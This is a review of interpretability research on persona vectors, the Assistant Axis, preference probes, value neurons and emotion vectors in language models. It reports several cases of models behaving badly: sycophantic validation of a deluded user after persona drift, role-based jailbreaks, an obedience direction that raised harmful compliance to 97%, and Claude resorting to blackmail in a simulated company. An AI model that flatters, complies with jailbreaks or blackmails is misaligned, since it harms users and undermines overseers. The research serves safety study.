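Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If answers with the trait average (3, 1) and answers with the opposite trait average (1, 1), the persona vector is the difference, (2, 0). To score a new answer with activation (2.5, 4), one scales the vector to length one, giving (1, 0), and takes the dot product, which is 2.5. The two groups score 3 and 1 on average, so the new answer is closer to the group with the trait. To steer an activation of (1.5, 4) with a strength of 0.5, one adds half the persona vector and gets (2.5, 4). The second number, which might represent the topic, stays the same.

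Real groups of answers differ in more than one way. If rude answers were also shorter and the second number rose with length, the averages might be (3, 0) and (1, 1), and the vector would be (2, −1). Steering with it would make answers both ruder and shorter, and a short polite answer would score as ruder than a long polite one. Using the same questions for both groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A vector that steers well may also not be the only one that does, a problem that *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses.

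Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Their models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They could steer all three traits, most effectively at middle to late layers. Pushing towards a trait generally worked better than pushing away from it.

A vector's label may not hold for other kinds of text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applies seven trait directions of this type to advice. The sycophancy direction barely distinguished advice built around pushback from advice with none, even though one would expect advice that pushes back against the user to lie at the unsycophantic end. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

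### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Researchers can also use persona vectors to measure how training changes a model. They take the difference between the model's average activation before and after fine-tuning and project it onto the vector. Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between this shift and how much of the trait the fine-tuned model showed. They also found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more evil, much as insecure code does. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on data written in an evil character moved a model further along the evil vector than training on incorrect advice did, and that the model became correspondingly more evil.

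A warning before training would be more useful. Chen and colleagues proposed running a dataset through the original model and flagging it if its answers project strongly onto the vector for an undesirable trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows where this works and where it fails. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training data was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The model also shifted further along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The data already showed those traits before training, and showed them more strongly the more wrong the answers were, so the vectors would have given a useful warning in this experiment.

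The researchers then taught the model false outcomes for 12 events, using two datasets for each. One contained answers from a model that had been told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other contained answers from a model that had read a coherent description of a world in which the outcome was true. Neither prompt appeared in the training data. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, yet the two projected about equally onto all eight persona vectors that the team tried. The projections evidently reflected that the answers were false, but not how much misalignment they would cause.

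Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the damage depends on whether the model still believes the true version after training. In the first type of dataset, a measure of that remaining belief correlated at 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions. If they are right, inspecting the text alone could not be fully reliable, because the outcome depends on what the model already believes and how far training changes it. Ordinary content filters did worse than the vectors. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it and a GPT-4o judge caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

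### Mapping 275 characters

A persona vector isolates one trait, but the Assistant has many. *The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and colleagues, therefore compares whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role from each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They collected another 1,200 answers from each model with no assigned role, using either no system prompt or a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

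A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had fully adopted the role, adopted it while still calling itself an AI, or not adopted it. For each of the first two groups with at least ten answers, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers at the middle layer, so a role could produce two vectors. They then subtracted the average of all the role vectors from each one to isolate what was distinctive about it, since there was no opposite prompt to subtract as in the trait procedure.

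They then applied principal component analysis to the 377 to 463 vectors from each model. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Gemma needed 4 such components to account for 70% of the variation between roles, Qwen needed 8 and Llama needed 19. The first component was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 in how the roles lined up along it. These were the most extreme roles in two of them:

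| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | evaluator, examiner, reviewer, analyst, consultant | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile, actor |
| Llama 3.3 70B | interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan, bard |

The models' ordinary answers lay very near the consultant end of this component and far from the ends of the next nine. So these characters differed most in how much they resembled the Assistant. The second component varied more between models. In Qwen and Llama it ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

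The choice of roles must affect this result, and a list with fewer fantastical roles and more ordinary jobs might have had a different main component. As a partial check, the team repeated the analysis with 240 traits. One end of the first component again had qualities typical of an assistant, such as calm and conscientiousness, while the other had flippancy and bitterness. Activations also contain more than role differences. The components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' answers to ordinary chat messages, and much of the rest probably concerns content and syntax.

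Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the ordinary Assistant minus the average over roles the model fully adopted. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first component. They recommend this definition because the first component may capture something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their main models, the first component did not clearly separate the Assistant from other characters.

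Other definitions of the Assistant direction give related but different vectors. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasts the Assistant with only five roles from the far end of the axis and gets a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the published one. For vectors built from other languages, similarity to the English vector fell from 0.92 to 0.71 as the languages became less well resourced. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only as a scale for measuring role-play and explicitly does not treat it as the unique direction of the Assistant, which seems the safer reading.

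### Drift away from the Assistant

Steering along the axis changes how the model identifies itself. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, the answer was normally Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, the answer was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful role, which worked between 65% and 89% of the time without steering.

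The researchers also used the axis to track models through conversations without steering them. For each turn, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the model's answer and projected the average onto the axis. A falling value meant that the model was moving away from the Assistant. Three other language models played the user. With each of them, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI.

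The models stayed close to the Assistant end in conversations about coding, and mostly stayed close in those about writing. They moved away in conversations about emotional problems or AI. In one example, a user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from the Assistant end, told the user they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer.

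The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So the measurements only partly support the word "drift", which suggests that small movements add up. Technical questions could bring the model back, as happened when a user asked Qwen for explanations after giving it the role of an insider trader. A long conversation can still have a cumulative effect, because each user message responds to what came earlier.

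Distance from the Assistant moderately predicts harmful behaviour. The researchers gave each model a role and asked it an innocuous question, then a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Angel and demon roles were similarly far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore indicates whether the model has left its usual character, but not whether the new character is good or bad.

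To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position *τ* on the axis *a* and replaced each activation *h* with

*h − a · min(h·a − τ, 0)*

If the minimum is 2, this moves an activation at 0.5 up by 1.5 and leaves an activation at 3 unchanged. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, the method reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by trying many combinations on these tests, so the figure may slightly overstate the effect. The result is still good evidence that moving activations along the axis affects behaviour.

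### Whether base models already have the axis

The Assistant Axis might come from post-training or from differences between characters that models learned in pretraining. To investigate this, Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the instruct (post-trained) versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions.

Base models have not learned to take turns in a conversation, so the researchers gave them unfinished first-person sentences. Three were about the speaker's purpose, such as "My job is to", and two were about character, such as "I would describe myself as". Each model completed every sentence 400 times at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the completions in a few words and sorted them into categories.

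Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, including therapists and consultants. Speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose became much less common in both models. Descriptions of character more often included words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

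Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The experiment supports part of this. The base models had never been trained as assistants, yet a direction taken from an assistant coherently changed the kind of person speaking in their text. They must already have been able to respond to that direction by producing helpful, professional speakers.

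But the axis came from post-trained models, so the test cannot show that the base models had organised their characters along it. Post-training could have built the axis by combining directions the base models already had, and a base model would respond to that combination in much the same way. The experiment also does not show how much of the Assistant comes from these human characters, because it tested only what the axis does in a base model, not what the axis leaves out.

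In a second comparison, done only for Gemma, the researchers recorded the base model's activations as it read answers written by the instruct version, then repeated the principal component analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct version, and the ordinary Assistant again lay at one end of the first. This shows that the base model represents the differences between these texts in nearly the same way when it reads them, but the comparison did not test whether it would write a similar set of characters, or an Assistant, by itself. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, reports more broadly that the axes extracted from base and post-trained models looked very similar.

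A stricter test would be to extract the axis from text the base model wrote and then use it to steer the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for single traits, but not for the Assistant as a whole.

### Adding and subtracting traits

If a character is made of traits, we should be able to build one by adding persona vectors. Feng and colleagues tried this with the Big Five, a psychological model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They extracted a vector for each end of each dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", and tested the steered model on scenarios adapted from a standard personality questionnaire.

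Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most traits, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number the vector was multiplied by. On a separate benchmark of personality control, steering Llama 3 8B scored 9.60, nearly matching fine-tuning (9.61) and slightly exceeding the best prompting method (9.43).

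Adding trait vectors has the most predictable effect when they are at right angles. Adding *b* times a vector *u* to an activation changes its projection onto another vector *v*, scaled to length one, by *b(u·v)*, which is zero only if the two are perpendicular. Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately perpendicular, but there are exceptions. The nervous and careless vectors point partly in the same direction, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as distracted. Vectors for opposite traits, such as outgoing and solitary, had strongly negative similarities. The researchers take this as confirmation that the traits are opposites, but the method partly guarantees it, because a prompt to suppress one trait tends also to be a prompt to show the other.

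Some traits are also easier to change than others. Pushing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along the careless vector raised its carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100. Pushing it equally hard along the self-interested vector raised its self-interest score only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this smaller increase to safety training.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) surveyed a broader set of 53 traits, including some specific to therapists, teachers and AI agents. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Traits with a lower starting score were steerable if steering added at least 10 points and intractable if it did not. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were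 natural and 5 were intractable. The standard method produced no vector for the remaining trait, evil, because the model refused to write the examples.

The natural traits appear to result from training. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 therapist traits were desirable, and the models' defaults matched the psychologist's judgments on 16. The survey tested only post-trained models, so it does not show when they acquired these defaults.

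Zeng and colleagues suggest that agentic behaviour is a default and not a dormant direction. Their measurements can't fully support that distinction, since a trait that already scores 95 has almost no room to rise. Subtracting a trait's vector is more informative. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, adding the "dependable" vector did not change a score that started at 93.5, but subtracting it lowered the score to 68.9. A default trait can therefore have a direction that affects it, which a test that only adds the vector would miss.

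The survey also suggests that vector arithmetic has limits. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, applying both vectors at full strength. Some pairs of steerable traits interfered with each other, and both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each vector was applied alone. This never happened when one of the traits was a default. The size of the combined push may partly explain the interference. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 1.4 times as long, which moves the activation further from its normal range.

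### Sounding generous and acting generously

In most of these experiments, a judge model reads an answer and scores how strongly it expresses a trait. Games give a more concrete measure because the model has to make a choice. Sun and Zhang extracted an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B using 50 moral dilemmas and then had the model play six games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism. Its explanations also changed, from maximising utility to being kind.

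Making the model more selfish was harder. Moderate steering away from altruism had a slight effect, and stronger steering made it offer more in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line. Very strong steering in either direction made the answers less coherent, so damage to the model could explain some of these results.

Even when steering worked as intended, it affected the judge's ratings of the model's language and the model's actual choices differently. In a game about compensating another player for an earlier loss, the strongest altruism steering tripled the judge's rating of the model's altruism but increased the amount it offered by only half. The difference was larger for forgiveness, where steering raised the judge's ratings in every game but made the model's choices less forgiving in several.

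One of these was the Trust Game, in which the model can send money to a partner. The money is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. In this version, the partner had previously kept everything. With strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and consider what it might gain by investing. A small payment is arguably a reasonable way to forgive a betrayal, so the choice may be less inconsistent than it looks. But someone who saw only the judge's rating would have thought the model had become more trusting with its money.

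The extraction method may contribute to this gap. Sun and Zhang selected examples by how forgiving GPT-4.1-mini rated their text, so the resulting vector could partly represent forgiving language. They then used the same model to rate the steered answers, and it may have given that language high scores again. They acknowledge this circularity and the limits of testing one small model. One check would be to select the examples by how much money the model sent and see whether the resulting vector points in the same direction.

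## Finding values, preferences and emotions in activations

What a model says doesn't always match what it chooses, so researchers who look for values often start from choices. But if those choices change whenever someone rewords the question, the network may not contain a stable value.

### Whether a model has stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models have stable preferences. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

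The researchers then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )*

Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 84% of the time, and a bicycle over an umbrella 69% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root is 1, and utilities of 1.5 for the parrot, 0.5 for the bicycle and 0 for the umbrella reproduce both figures. The model should then pick the parrot over the umbrella 93% of the time. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it usually picks the umbrella, its preferences are circular and no set of utilities fits them well.

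Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. On open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and their accuracy approached that of the fitted utilities as models grew.

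More capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' pretraining data overlaps, but they did not test this, and similar post-training could have the same effect.

Their most disputed result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, which they calculated by fitting a curve to its choices between different numbers of lives saved. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model about pairs drawn from the same 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when a four-point scale forced it to favour one side, but it answered "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included a neutral option.

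Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, as did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

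These findings can both be true. Mazeika and colleagues showed that choices in one format predict other choices in the same format, while Khan and colleagues changed the format. A model could be consistent within each format and still differ between them. The neutral answers are also ambiguous, because a person might sincerely say that all lives count equally and still lean the same way whenever forced to choose. But a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed to decline to rank is weak support for the claim in *Utility Engineering* that the bias is "deeply ingrained". Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

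Newer models are still consistent within a format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven of them on religion, animals, countries and policy, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more concrete by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked. The models tended to agree with one another, for example in preferring to explain a concept rather than give relationship advice. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. Choosing and doing tasks is closer to an assistant's normal work than ranking hypothetical deaths, so task choices are a reasonable place to start looking inside the network.

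### A direction that tracks preferred tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of such choices in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful prompts. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which to complete. The researchers then fitted a utility to each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

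Gilg and colleagues then showed the model each task by itself and recorded the residual stream at the boundary between the user's message and the model's answer. In Gemma, they recorded it at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. They used a linear probe to predict the task's utility from this activation, and they call the probe's weight vector the preference vector.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

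A probe could do well on this test just by recognising types of task that the model likes or dislikes, such as fiction and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a network that summarises a text's content without access to the chat model's activations. This probe was less accurate than the probes trained on the activations of the two chat models, and the difference was larger when the test topic was new.

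Changing the persona while keeping the task the same gives a stricter test. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject and supplied an answer that fulfilled each request. They then recorded the probe's score at the end of each answer, first under the default Assistant and then under a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. The table shows the average score in Gemma for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

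| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored harmful tasks, such as the phishing email Beckmann and Butlin describe, above harmless ones, while the text encoder still scored them lower. This result is less general than the table suggests, because in Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the evil persona only brought the difference closer to zero. Other prompts could also change the sign of the text encoder's score. For example, a prompt telling the model to lie reversed the encoder's ranking of true and false statements.

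Subtler changes give better evidence. The researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about one interest, such as whether the person found talks on AI fascinating or painfully dull. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the probe's score rose more for the task matching that interest than for any of the other 49 tasks. The probe also tracked the model's choices when instructions conflicted, for example when a prompt expressed a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese.

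The vector probably measures something broader than liking a task, perhaps a general sense of approval that applies to facts as well. Although the researchers trained it only on task choices, it also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

When the researchers steered Gemma by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. In a small pilot with Qwen, the same steering method barely changed the model's choices, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's. Steering along a direction that accurately predicts a model's preferences therefore does not always change them.

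Gemma also doesn't seem to need this direction to make its choices. When the researchers deleted it from every token, 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, and deleting a random direction changed more of them. The information needed for a choice is probably spread over many directions, so Gilg and colleagues claim that a direction with these properties exists, but not that it is the only one.

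Another experiment shows that some of the information at the boundary between turns isn't about value. By that point, Gemma has apparently stored both which task it will choose and whether that task was listed first or second. The researchers copied Gemma's end-of-turn activation from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. In one set of tests, this reversed Gemma's choice about 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still changed about 31% of the time.

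### One direction for every persona, or one for each

If each persona had its own representation of what is good, we could learn little about other characters from a probe trained on the Assistant. To test this in Gemma, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of the Assistant and six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. They trained a separate probe on each.

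A probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences would do fairly well on a persona with similar tastes, even if it detected nothing about that persona, so the results have to be compared with how similar the personas' preferences are. The evil persona is the most informative case because its preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. For all 42 ordered pairs of personas, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest. Steering along the Assistant's vector also worked for every persona, raising the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%.

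These personas therefore share some of their representation of preference, but not all of it. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one persona to another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the first persona's preferences (0.67) than with the second's (0.43). Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71, as one would expect if each persona combined a common component with some of its own.

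The shared component does not seem to represent obedience to the prompt, because the researchers could steer the evil persona towards harmless tasks, which it had been prompted to despise. They also found no sign of a single hidden character behind all the personas, an idea the shoggoth cartoon might suggest. A probe's errors were no closer to the Assistant's preferences than to the mathematician's.

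Results for personas produced by fine-tuning are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also worked on all eleven fine-tuned characters tested, including one trained to hide malice in its advice. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, probes did not transfer between the sadist and the ordinary assistant in either direction (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). The fine-tuning may have created a partly new set of preferences, which would not fit well with the theory that training selects existing characters. Qwen is also much larger, so it may have room to represent each persona's preferences separately, while a smaller model has to reuse the same representations.

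The evidence so far favours representations partly shared across personas over one universal direction or a separate direction for each persona, but most of it comes from prompted characters in one model.

### Default values and prompted values

A preference vector indicates how much a character likes something but not why. To study particular values, researchers often use a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It distinguishes ten basic values that recur across cultures: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence, for example, is close to universalism and opposite achievement. The ten values fall into four groups: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and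 self-enhancement.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model represents a value in the same way when it expresses it by default and when a prompt tells it to. They had several models answer 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's values, with and without a system prompt to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers compared the average activations of answers that did and did not express the value, as for a persona vector. This gave each value an intrinsic vector, from the unprompted answers, and a prompted vector.

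The two vectors pointed partly in the same direction. To test what each contributed by itself, Han and colleagues removed the part of one that lay along the other:

*v_int − ((v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)) · v_prompt*

If the intrinsic vector were (2, 1) and the prompted vector (4, 0), the fraction would be 8/16, and subtracting half the prompted vector would leave (0, 1).

The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the full intrinsic and prompted vectors, and with what remained of each after removing their overlap. They then gave the model a questionnaire that describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each, on a six-point scale. The full intrinsic vectors raised the score for the intended value by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and the full prompted vectors raised it by 2.21. With the overlap removed, the intrinsic vectors kept about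 a quarter of their effect on the questionnaire and the prompted vectors about three quarters, but both kept about half when the model answered in its own words. The advantage of the prompted vectors may therefore have as much to do with filling in questionnaires as with values.

The direction shared by a value's intrinsic and prompted vectors seems to represent the value itself. Han and colleagues extracted this shared direction for each of the ten values and plotted the results in two dimensions, which captured 72.5% of the variation between them. The values formed groups that resembled Schwartz's four, and their arrangement matched his circle better than chance. The differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors showed no such pattern.

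Steering with the intrinsic vectors produced more varied wording than steering with the prompted ones. Neurons associated with the intrinsic form of achievement responded to mentions of personal projects and overcoming setbacks, even when the text did not name the value. Neurons associated with the prompted form of a value responded more to obvious keywords, such as "threat" for security.

The prompted vector also tended to differ from the intrinsic one in a similar way across all ten values, and this common difference increased obedience. When Han and colleagues added it to Llama 3.1 8B while a system prompt encouraged the model to comply with harmful requests, the attack success rate on one standard benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

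The design of the experiment may explain this effect. Every prompt in the prompted condition told the model to express the value, so the answers that expressed it were also the ones that obeyed. Persona vectors should be less affected, because they are computed by comparing answers that obeyed opposite instructions. The obedience direction also worked in base models with no instruction tuning, which suggests that at least some of what it acts on comes from pretraining. In this study, "intrinsic" means only that the finished model expresses the value unprompted, regardless of where the value came from.

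### Value neurons

A direction in the residual stream combines the output of many neurons. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the individual neurons responsible for each of Schwartz's four groups of values. GPT-4o wrote 15,000 questions about everyday situations and 640 descriptions of people who held a value or its opposite. The model under study then answered the questions while playing one of these people.

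For each neuron, the researchers measured how often its total activation over a prompt was positive. If this happened in 40% of prompts describing the value and 35% of those describing its opposite, the difference *δ* was 5 percentage points. They assigned a neuron to the value if *δ* was at least 3 points, and to the opposite if it was −3 or lower. Fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B qualified (at most 57 out of 14,336), and most of those were in the middle layers.

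To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues multiplied the activation of its neurons by *1 + δγ*, with *γ* set to 2, and blocked any positive activation of the opposing neurons. To weaken the value, they did the reverse. A language model then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Value group | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
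| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 |

The difference is more than two points in every row, and editing the same number of random neurons had no substantial effect. But the tables don't include scores for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much of the change came from strengthening or weakening. Judging by the formula, blocking neurons may matter more. For a neuron with a *δ* of 5 points, the strengthening edit multiplies the activation by only 1.1, while the same edit removes all positive activation from opposing neurons.

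Su and colleagues also compared their method with three others that were not designed to find values. For openness to change in Llama 3.1 8B, neurons selected by those methods produced 73% to 84% of the difference in the table, so many overlapping sets of neurons can apparently influence a value. This fits Gilg and colleagues' finding that Gemma could make nearly all the same choices without its preference vector. Su and colleagues selected their neurons using answers the model gave while playing an assigned character, so the neurons may be more involved in prompted values than in those the model shows by default.

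### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are closely related to preferences because both involve treating something as good or bad. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of 171 emotion concepts, including desperation and calm. Hollowell describes their method in detail in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Claude wrote 12 stories for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 everyday topics, 205,200 in total, and the emotion was clear in each story.

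For each emotion, the researchers averaged Claude's activations over the stories for that emotion, starting from the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to become clear. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions, as Lu and colleagues did with roles. They then removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflected other properties of the text.

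The resulting vectors were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The direction along which they varied most accounted for about 27% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence). The second direction accounted for about 14% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how agitated or calm each emotion is (arousal).

The vectors also affected what Claude did. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe an experiment in which Claude, placed in a simulated company, used blackmail in 22% of trials. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72%. Steering the other way reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues say Claude has "functional emotions", states that play a role similar to emotions in people, but they do not claim that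 it feels them.

They expected the broad pattern to appear in other models, with details that depend on size and training. Hollowell tested this on Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which also tested whether the pattern requires post-training. He generated new stories with Claude and otherwise followed the original procedure as closely as he could. The first two directions accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation, almost the same as in Claude, and the first correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

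This is good evidence that a model can learn the organisation of emotion concepts in pretraining, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that probes detect emotion in text equally well in base and instruction-tuned models. Some of the organisation may come from the words themselves. In Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the network processes any context, valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48. Arousal correlated at only 0.18 and seems to depend more on context. However, Hollowell tested only how a base model processes emotional stories that Claude wrote. The link between desperation and blackmail involves how the Assistant acts and could still come from post-training.

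*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in two smaller instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and also found valence, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. In Apertus, valence became clear only in the second half of the network, while in Gemma it was clearest in the early layers and then faded. For arousal, the correlation was at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus but rose above 0.40 in both models with stories written by Gemma. An emotion vector therefore depends partly on which model wrote the examples, and a direction found at one layer may not represent the same thing at another.

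The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross dispute the term "functional emotions". In their view, an emotion must at least interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and then reorganise how the individual thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions.

They grant that Claude does some of the first. But brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so they think a consistent vector for fear is more like the concept of fear than the state of being afraid. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the vectors are averages over hundreds of stories, and an average would exist even if Claude represented fear quite differently from one story to the next. This is also a problem for Anthropic, since the average cannot show that each instance of fear shares a common signature.

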